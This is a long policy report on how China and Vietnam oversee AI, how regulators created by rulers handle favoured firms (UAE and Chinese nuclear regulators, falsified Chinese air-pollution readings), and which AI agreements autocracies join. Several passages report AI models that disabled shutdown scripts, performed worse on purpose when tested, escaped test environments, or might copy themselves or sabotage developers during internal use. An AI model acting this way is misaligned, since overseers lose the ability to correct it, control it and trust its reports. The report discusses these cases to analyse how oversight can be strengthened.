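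The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. Finally, it must answer at least 95% of a set of permitted questions, some of them about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

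The company then submits its results and supporting documents to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there check the documents, test the model with their own questions and send the case to the national CAC. Officials at either level can demand changes or withhold approval. Under the rules, this is a filing rather than a licence, but Asia Society describes it as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI.

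In April 2026 the CAC launched a nationwide campaign against AI services that had skipped the required filing, reviewed their content poorly or failed to label AI-generated material. Two months later it opened a platform for public complaints. Enforcement may still vary from place to place, since local officials also want their technology companies to grow.

### What the filing system misses

Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years the CAC concentrated on "content security", its term for the political risks of AI output. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) likewise found that the assessments under the 2023 measures focused mainly on politically sensitive content. A company can pass them without showing that its model is unable to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid.

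Testing by pass rate also works better for controlling political content than for preventing rare disasters. A model can pass even if it answers one in twenty of the questions it should refuse. If dangerous requests succeeded at that rate, someone who tried 20 differently worded requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts were independent. The authorities can't take back instructions for making a weapon the way they can delete an offensive remark about a leader.

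Another weakness is that the check happens only just before public release. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that the public can't access, so a company may train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it. The model might copy itself or sabotage its developer's work during internal use, before the check.

Newer rules also tend to measure risk by the number of users. The CAC's 2026 regulation on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction, requires a security assessment at launch and after major technical changes. It also requires an assessment when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to a post on a University of Cologne blog. These thresholds make sense for a product that might make people dependent on it, but a far more capable model with only 50 users would not reach them.

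Still, because of the filing system, the CAC knows which companies offer large models to the public, has experience testing hundreds of services, and can refuse a launch. Most governments have no comparable system. If Chinese leaders wanted to test whether models can help with biological weapons, they could add the test to a procedure that companies already follow, though the CAC would also need people who know how to run it and judge the results.

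### From forbidden topics to loss of control

Party leaders have asked for more attention to AI safety since 2024. That July, a meeting of the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 or so leaders, held its first session devoted to AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Singer and colleagues report that the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

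The CAC has responded mostly through TC260's technical documents rather than new binding rules. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, together with the national computer emergency response team. Contributors to version 2.0 included leading research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

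The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework already mentioned the risks of AI escaping human control and of access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons. Version 2.0, which is also non-binding, offers more practical advice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures for developers and users, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model. The framework also recommends emergency shutdown mechanisms and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, introduces principles for grading risks.

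These documents could still affect companies through technical standards. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and security (WG9), and Sheehan reports that the list of risks in version 2.0 now guides new batches of standards. Many Chinese standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. The political tests for chatbots began as a TC260 technical document and later became a national standard. WG9 could develop tests of dangerous capabilities into a standard in the same way, though the CAC does not yet appear to require such tests for a filing.

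Much of the new work so far concerns AI agents, systems that plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. A 90-page TC260 report from spring 2026 identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report's main concerns as practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

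On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China had treated agents as a distinct subject of regulation and as future digital infrastructure. The opinions' full title includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development". In July, TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*.

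TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is much more direct about frontier risks. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outrun human prediction and control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real computer systems. Western safety researchers worry about the same behaviour. The committee also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, so the framework serves China's industrial and diplomatic aims too.

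Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped write version 3.0, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang alongside another expert, who describes a plan to combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That would be a reasonable design, but it depends on the tests that Wang considers missing.

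The framework may still influence companies. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it guidance rather than mandatory law, but says regulators can use it as a yardstick. A company that wants the CAC's approval has reason to follow such guidance, but less reason to report that its own model misled testers if nobody else is likely to find out.

### Ethics reviews and the missing AI law

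One binding rule covers AI research before a product exists. In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other institutions published measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. According to Legal 500, these include highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings and systems that can influence human behaviour or public opinion.

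These reviews could catch a dangerous project much earlier than the CAC's filing system. But a committee of employees may be reluctant to stop their company's most valuable project. Companies can use an outside centre instead, and the measures forbid the same centre from conducting both the first review and the expert review of a project. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research arm of the industry ministry, is preparing to open such a centre, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). CAICT has relevant expertise, but its parent ministry's main job is to help the industry grow.

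China has no general AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and the State Council promised in May 2026 to speed it up, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports. The government has not published a draft. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law, partly on the grounds that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

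Three groups of legal scholars have drafted their own versions of an AI law. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes licences for high-risk activities and a dedicated AI regulator, which would settle who is in charge. A 13-page draft from Nanjing University would set broad principles and leave the details to later regulations. This is closer to China's current approach, which has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions.

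Even a dedicated regulator would answer to the Party. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a proposal for national AI regulators free from political interference and objects that in China "regulatory independence isn't really an aspiration". A new law could more realistically give one agency a clear duty to test frontier models and the legal power to demand access to them.

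### How China got an AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's official counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It grew out of lobbying by well-connected scientists and former officials. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, trace its origins to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Chinese experts who took severe AI risks seriously began to want a Chinese institute too. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

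The US government created an opening for a Chinese AI safety institute in 2024, when it prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign AI policy experts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body, and several groups set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. China still had no official institute when the network met in November. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris.

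The government chose a network of existing organisations instead of a new agency. Members include Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues think this design let the leadership avoid favouring one of them over the others. It also let China join international discussions without creating an agency that might slow its companies down. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, so the choice was not unique to one-party states.

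CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts internationally and advise the government at home. It does not test models, although several members do. In 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first.

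Its legal status is also unclear. Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC, but it is not formally part of the government. Nothing suggests that it can demand access to a model or delay a release, and a company could decline its advice without penalty. Geopolitechs expects a new China-led international organisation to replace it as the country's main channel for AI safety diplomacy.

CnAISDA may still have helped spread ideas. Singer and colleagues point to a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed through an industry alliance with ties to the industry ministry. CAICT, a CnAISDA member, was involved in that work. The commitments are voluntary, but they adapted an international idea for Chinese companies without a treaty. The same experts' warnings may also have influenced the leadership's recent language on AI risk, though their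 influence is hard to separate from that of the technology's rapid progress.

### Expertise without authority

Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap in Chinese AI oversight. The people who know most about testing advanced models have no power to stop a release. That power belongs to officials who lack the knowledge to judge the most serious risks. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped publish a framework for managing frontier risks, but it cannot order other developers to follow the framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can refuse to register a chatbot, but its experience is mainly in regulating online content.

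To close the gap, a government has to combine technical testing with national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders. China has agencies for each of these, but none that brings them together.

The United States has the same gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the government's main source of expertise in testing frontier models. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers under voluntary agreements, and it cannot block a release. A June 2026 executive order set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and encouraged, but did not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

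CAISI also faces political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new leader, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. An elected government can also leave its experts with little independence, although American newspapers were able to report both episodes.

China already requires a check before public release but needs better tests of dangerous capabilities. The United States has stronger tests but does not generally require models to pass them. It can also restrict models in other ways. In 2026 it used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, though this was an improvised use of trade law rather than a regular safety review.

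China may also have further to go on testing than its many institutes suggest. Asia Society finds that Chinese testers lack CAISI's close relationships with developers and its links to security agencies. The US Department of Energy, for instance, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and there is no known Chinese equivalent. A secret programme might exist, since the Ministry of State Security takes part in cyber testing, but other governments could not rely on tests they know nothing about.

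This comparison suggests that concentrated power does not automatically produce coordinated oversight. Xi could order the CAC, the laboratories and the security services to work together, and Chinese leaders have known about frontier risks for several years, but they have so far preferred to keep responsibility divided and put growth first. The gap also complicates talks between the two countries, because neither can easily send a delegation that both understands the tests and can promise to act on the results.

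### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam has a general AI law, which China lacks. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026 as the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The Communist Party controls the Assembly and the selection of candidates, so no opposition party could have defeated the bill.

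Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology drafted the country's AI law and leads its enforcement. It also promotes the industry, much as SDAIA does in Saudi Arabia. Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026) shows that much of the law deals with infrastructure, technological sovereignty and support for businesses. In August 2026 the ministry was developing its approach to risk while encouraging foreign companies to invest more in Vietnamese AI, as Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026) reports.

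Vietnam's AI law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems before release and notify the ministry if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system must also go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against technical requirements. The law requires transparency and lets people supervise AI systems and intervene in them (Viet Nam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*, 2026). Companies must report serious incidents. Systems that serve only defence, security or cryptography are exempt.

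Vietnam's approach resembles the European Union's more than China's. A Vietnamese bank adopting AI would first consider how much harm the system could do, whereas a Chinese chatbot company would first consider what its model might say. Vietnam also censors the internet, but mainly under other laws, and the Ministry of Public Security leads on cybersecurity and personal data. The science ministry can therefore concentrate on other harms, but it lacks the political weight that the CAC gets from its place in the Party.

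Much of the system depends on later rules, such as a government decree that lists 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). A list helps companies know their duties and makes it harder for them to choose a convenient rating. But it works best for systems with a definite purpose. A general-purpose model can help with homework or with a cyberattack, so its danger depends more on its capabilities than on its official use.

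Vietnam is also creating a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision with some protection from legal penalties. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) explains that Vietnamese generative AI systems can take part if they meet the conditions. Officials could learn from the sandbox how such models behave, but its main purpose is to help domestic developers, and it is not a safety test that every powerful model must pass.

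It is too early to judge how Vietnam's AI law will be enforced. Companies whose systems were already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Before those deadlines, the ministry can still demand the suspension of a system that threatens serious harm, but it would first need to recognise the threat, and as of late 2026 it had no known team for testing frontier models.

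The ministry seems aware that it needs more capacity. When asked in September 2026 about calls to slow AI development, it said Vietnam would keep using AI while strengthening its ability to govern the risks, according to Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026). A slowdown would have little direct effect on Vietnam, because its companies do not build models near the frontier. The more immediate problem is that Vietnamese businesses rely on powerful foreign models, and Vietnamese officials cannot easily inspect the developers.

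### What each country can oversee

| | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| **Main regulator** | CAC | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| **Legal basis** | Separate rules for each technology | One AI law, with decrees |
| **Before release** | Filing and tests for public services that could influence opinion | Self-classification, with an assessment if high-risk |
| **Main concern so far** | Political content | Harm from particular uses |
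| **Enforcement** | Active, including a 2026 campaign | Too new to judge |
| **Frontier risks** | Detailed guidance, no known mandatory tests | No known testing programme |

China can find and stop public chatbots that break its content rules. It could probably also stop a model that its leaders already believed was dangerous. But it has not shown that its regulators would discover a dangerous model themselves, particularly one that a company uses only internally. This is a serious weakness because Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier.

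In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China* that the CAC had raised concerns about loss of control and about AI in biology. This suggests that the most powerful regulator has started to take these risks seriously, which is a reason for more optimism. China also moved quickly once chatbots became a priority, issuing binding rules within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. For two years it has had a framework that covers loss of control, but it has not made the relevant tests mandatory. Given its speed on chatbots, the delay probably reflects priorities more than ability.

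Vietnam can keep a register of risky systems and require the businesses that use them to take precautions, but it could not judge a new frontier model without outside help. This limitation matters less for an international agreement than China's weakness does, because Vietnam does not train such models or host much of the compute they need. It could still take part by reporting incidents and using other countries' test results.

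A limit on large training runs would expose a different gap in China's oversight. The CAC's files cover services open to the public, not chips or what each data centre does. The NDRC and the industry ministry know more about computing infrastructure, and both are trying to expand it. China would have to require one of these three bodies to track large training runs from the start, including those that never lead to a public product.

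## Whether a regulator created by the ruler can restrain favoured firms

No AI agency in China, Vietnam or the Gulf appears to have publicly blocked a frontier model from a company its country's leaders favour. Older regulators in China and the UAE have faced similar conflicts. The UAE's nuclear regulator, which the president created by decree, had to decide when a state-owned company could start its reactors. In China, one regulator oversees state-owned nuclear companies, and the environment ministry has spent years trying to get honest pollution readings from city governments.

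### The UAE's nuclear regulator

In September 2009 the United Arab Emirates' president, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, issued *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009*, which created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). Only FANR may license a nuclear facility, and a company needs its approval at each stage, from choosing a site to operating the reactor. FANR can refuse a licence, though it must give reasons, and it can suspend licences and inspect facilities without warning. Anyone who runs a nuclear facility without a licence faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 10 million dirhams (about $2.7 million).

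The law protects FANR better from the companies it regulates than from the rulers. Board members may not take part in the nuclear business, even indirectly. FANR must publish its licensing decisions, its reasons and any penalties, though it may withhold information when doing so is in the public interest. But the Cabinet appoints the board for three-year terms and can replace members for mismanagement or for acting against FANR's "interests or objectives", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any serious disagreement.

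Three months later Sheikh Khalifa, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to build the country's reactors. He had now founded both the regulator and the company it would regulate, but he put different people in charge of them. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who now sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council, chaired ENEC but had no seat on FANR's board.

FANR's early leaders were experienced foreigners. One of the board's first decisions was to appoint William Travers, a former executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as director-general, according to MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009). His successor, Christer Viktorsson, also came from abroad.

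The UAE had a strong reason to build a credible regulator because it needed foreign technology. Mondaq's *The UAE* dates the country's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States to 17 December 2009, ten days before ENEC chose a South Korean group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors. The Korean design drew on American technology, so the project needed American cooperation. In return, the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. It wrote that ban into the same law that created FANR. The American conditions dealt more with weapons than with reactor safety, but a regulator that plainly took orders from ENEC would have made the programme look less trustworthy.

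The UAE also invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its regulator. The IAEA sent 13 senior experts from 12 countries, who reported their findings in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011). They approved of the basic system but advised FANR and other bodies to set targets for training Emirati staff. A later IAEA team found that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 earlier findings. Both teams came at the government's request and had no power to stop the project, but they gave foreign suppliers and governments an informed opinion from outside the UAE.

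### Two years with a finished reactor

FANR's hardest test came at Barakah, the plant ENEC was building on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city. The first reactor was due to start in 2017, but that May ENEC announced a year's delay because Nawah, the company it had set up with KEPCO to run the plant, was not ready for a licence. In September the energy minister said the reactor would definitely operate in 2018. But Arab News' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get license yet* reports that early in 2018 Viktorsson told journalists FANR could not yet license Nawah or say when it would.

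Builders finished the reactor in March 2018. A year later Viktorsson was "not yet ready to issue the operating licence", according to World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*. The main problem was staff readiness. Nawah had recruited 1,800 people, and Gulf Business' *UAE nuclear body says not ready to licence company to operate plant* attributes the delay to their training. MEES (2019), an energy newsletter, reports that FANR would not license Nawah until key staff had spent enough time observing KEPCO's first reactor of the same type.

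FANR issued the licence in February 2020. By then it had made more than 185 inspections and about 2,000 requests for further information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. The reactor had been finished for 23 months. At 90% of its 1.4-gigawatt capacity, it could have generated about 21 terawatt-hours in that time, so the delay was expensive for a state-owned company.

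This was a delay rather than a refusal, and FANR may not have had to overrule anyone. In *UAE's first nuclear power plant delayed until late 2019 or 2020*, Langton reports that Nawah reviewed its own readiness in 2018 and moved the start date. There is also no public sign that the rulers pressed FANR to hurry. But a minister had promised a date, and FANR let it pass by more than a year. That is reasonable evidence that a regulator created by decree can hold back a state-owned company when the rulers want it to do its job. It is unknown whether FANR could resist the rulers themselves.

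FANR has since moved closer to the government. In June 2026 the president appointed its new director-general, Hamad Al Kaabi, by federal decree (Emirates 24|7, *UAE President appoints Hamad Al Kaabi as nuclear regulation chief*, 2026). The 2009 law had given that choice to the board, though the government may have since amended the law. Al Kaabi had represented the UAE at the IAEA since 2008, so he knows the field well, but in that job he spoke for the government that owns the reactors.

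### Competence without independence in China

China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) started in 1984 under the body that oversees the nuclear industry. *Nuclear Power in China* (Andrews-Speed, 2023) explains that the government moved it to the environmental agency in 1998. That agency is now a ministry, and the NNSA's head is a vice minister. The move separated the regulator from the officials who promote nuclear power, but not from the political leadership. Economic planners and the State Council still decide how many reactors China builds.

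Chinese leaders have been willing to slow the nuclear industry down. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, they suspended all new construction and ordered inspections of every plant operating or under construction. Building resumed on the coast in late 2012, but the government cut its 2020 capacity target from 80 gigawatts to 58 and set aside plans for inland plants. By 2022 it was planning three inland plants again.

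According to official statistics, China's reactors have had no event above level 2 on the seven-level international scale, but Andrews-Speed describes a weak safety culture. The government acknowledged 16 safety failures from human error in 2016, some of which involved staff "pressing the wrong buttons". Anecdotal evidence suggests that managers can ignore inspectors' requirements and that technical staff hesitate to report failings. In 2021, confusion over a fuel-rod problem at a plant in Guangdong showed how little outsiders could learn about such incidents.

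International reviewers have been more positive. In 2016 an IAEA team urged China to guarantee the regulator's independence in its planned nuclear safety law (UN News). In July 2025, after 12 days in China, another team called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted", and the team's leader described the regulator as independent (IAEA, 2025). But the team also recommended a comprehensive programme to oversee safety culture and worried about staffing because the number of operating reactors had grown from 32 to 59 in nine years.

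These accounts are compatible. Visiting experts can judge rules, procedures and staff, but they are unlikely to see a manager ignore an inspector. The NNSA seems to be a competent regulator that accepts outside advice and is effective as long as China's leaders want safe reactors. They have good reason to, because a serious accident would be hard to hide and would damage the Party and China's reactor exports.

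### False readings from Chinese cities

Air pollution was harder to control because the people who reported it gained from reporting less of it. Since 2005, the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, which can conflict with their incentive to promote economic growth (Fisman, Wang and Ye, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, 2026). A falsely low reading let a leader appear to meet the target without closing any factories.

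At first, cities counted their own "blue sky days", when pollution stayed below a set level. According to slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2014 study by Ghanem and Zhang detected manipulation because too many days fell just below that level. From 2013, the central government had provinces build a network of about 1,500 automated monitoring stations in 367 cities.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automated monitoring to measure how much pollution cities had been hiding. Cities switched on different days. Air quality should not change abruptly on the day a new system starts, so a sudden jump in the readings probably comes from the change in reporting. Across 654 before-and-after comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new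 readings were accurate, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution, since 1/1.35 is roughly 0.74.

Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had kept them from protecting themselves. The central government got better information once it stopped relying on local officials to record the readings. It did this without elections or independent courts, but only because leaders in Beijing wanted accurate data and local officials were the ones hiding it.

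Some officials then tampered with the machines by spraying water near the sensors or, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government responded by taking the stations away from the cities and hiring six private companies to run them. It paid the companies itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow too close to local officials.

The cities got around this too, because they could still buy other goods and services from the company that ran their stations. Fisman and colleagues found that after the reform, the probability that a city had given the company such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted again. Once a city had signed a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. Officials also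 took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in cities with such contracts, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the reform. The range is wide, and satellite measurements are less precise than ground measurements. The same problem could arise in AI if a testing firm depends on other business from the developer it checks. China's proposed mix of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks would therefore need rules against such contracts.

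### Enforcement by campaign

When ordinary enforcement fails, Chinese leaders often turn to campaigns. They announce a priority, agencies punish many violators over a few weeks or months, and then attention moves elsewhere. In Hebei and Shandong, local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

In an autocracy, regulatory campaigns can restrain even very powerful companies. In November 2020, Chinese authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation shortly before. But the regulators acted once the leadership had turned against Ant, so the case provides little evidence about whether they could restrain a company still in favour.

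Enforcement by campaign suits some AI problems better than others. The internet regulator's 2026 campaign could find unregistered chatbots because they were still online, but a dangerous training run might begin and end between two campaigns. Developers may also learn to watch the leadership's mood more closely than the written rules.

### How an AI treaty could fail in China

Suppose China joined a treaty that capped training runs and left enforcement to a national regulator. A leading developer might ask the regulator to leave part of a run out of a report, or to accept a weak safety test. A regulator without political protection would struggle to refuse if senior officials supported the developer. Each concession might look minor, but together they could let the developer exceed the cap. Since China's regulators answer to the Party, the nuclear example suggests asking for competent staff,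 published information and regular outside inspection rather than full independence.

Local officials are another weak point. Cities and provinces value their AI companies and data centres as sources of growth and prestige. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built up a cloud-computing industry. Officials there could delay an inspection or warn a company that one was coming. Central inspection teams would help. Other countries could also offer monitoring equipment, training and standard procedures as technical assistance. This would let them see more of what happens locally without accusing anyone of cheating.

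Companies might evade the limit without any official's help. A developer could train several models just below the threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and then combine them into a more capable one. The paperwork for each run would look legal. Chips that log their own use would make this harder, as would saved copies of a model from different stages of its training. The Party committees inside Chinese companies could also check compliance, though they might care more about beating American rivals. Whoever maintains the logs would need to be free of side deals, which the companies that run the air monitors were not.

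The leadership could also change its mind. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets. If it learns to make enough advanced chips at home, it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty or cheating on it, and no Chinese regulator could stop the leadership from doing either. Foreign governments could try to discourage this by threatening sanctions or offering China a share of the economic benefits from advanced AI. An offer of chips would be weaker, because China would no longer need them.

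The remedies also partly conflict. Stronger central control would make it harder for cities and companies to cheat, but would leave the treaty even more dependent on a few leaders in Beijing, so central control makes most sense when combined with checks by foreigners. The United States has similar problems. Its states also compete for data centres, and it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 when it wanted missile defences.

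### What the working regulators had in common

Where regulators succeeded, the ruler expected to lose foreign technology, public confidence or exports if safety failed. These regulators were separate from the companies they oversaw, and nuclear companies needed approval before a visible step such as loading fuel. FANR and the NNSA also had trained staff, decades of international standards to draw on, and foreign experts who examined their work. A regulator also needs data that the people it judges cannot alter or buy, as the air monitoring case shows.

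| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator separate from developers** | No in Abu Dhabi, more so at federal level | No | Mostly | Mostly, but it promotes the industry |
| **Approval before a risky step** | None for large models | None for large models | Before public release of some services | Assessment of high-risk systems |
| **Staff who can test frontier models** | None known | None known | In laboratories more than in the regulator | None known |
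| **Foreign peer review** | None known | None known | None known | None known |

China's internet regulator comes closest, though it checks services only shortly before public release. All four countries also lack an agreed way to show that an AI system is safe, which nuclear regulators had, so hiring experienced foreigners would help less in AI than it did at FANR.

The UAE could fix the most obvious weakness by copying its own nuclear law. It could bar people with posts at G42 or MGX from the body that regulates those firms, require a licence before a large training run, and publish the reasons for each decision. The United States has the leverage to ask for these changes because the UAE depends on American chips, as it depended on American nuclear cooperation in 2009.

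## Which AI agreements non-democratic governments join, and why

Non-democratic governments have joined most of the AI agreements open to them. Joining has required little of them so far, because no AI agreement between governments limits what anyone may train or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. Their choices can still be evidence of what they want. Democracies have refused to sign some of the same agreements.

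### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The signatories included China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Rwanda. They agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but the declaration did not require them to change their domestic laws or policies.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers made a more specific promise: to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Rwanda among its 27 countries. It does not list China, which had signed at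 Bletchley, or Brazil and Ireland, which are both democracies.

FE News reported that the governments hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready for discussion before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, so both the democracies and the Gulf monarchies missed this target.

China and the UAE signed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit. The statement barely covered dangerous capabilities, so signing it was little evidence of greater concern for safety. A year later in New Delhi, China, the United States and Britain all endorsed a declaration based on voluntary cooperation.

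### Agreements that autocracies cannot easily join

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights and take democratic values into account, as GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains.

Under the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each party must also report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done. None of the summit statements required this much, though the convention does not provide for inspections and governments can leave out AI they use for national security. According to Magliveras (2026), fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention by August 2026 and none had ratified it, so no state owes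 a report yet. Most of the governments that have not ratified it are democracies.

China and the Gulf monarchies have not had much chance to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Crowell & Moring's *Council of Europe's First Legally Binding International Treaty on AI* lists the 11 non-members that took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, but not China or any Gulf state. Other countries can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force. China and the Gulf monarchies might well decline an invitation, since the treaty's subject includes democracy.

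The international network of AI safety institutes also consists mostly of democracies. It grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed. Singapore was the only autocracy among the ten. The network's members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but they do not check on one another.

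Every country can take part in the United Nations' work on AI, which includes a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue that first met in July 2026. Magliveras thinks these bodies cannot lead to binding rules. Even so, when the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

### China's own organisation

China has meanwhile built its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37. By a rough count, three-quarters are autocracies, including Russia, Iran, Vietnam and Cuba. The democracies include Brazil, South Africa and Senegal.

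India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders. India also stayed out, and Ludovika, a Hungarian university site, links this partly to Pakistan's membership. Among the Gulf monarchies, Oman joined but the UAE and Saudi Arabia did not.

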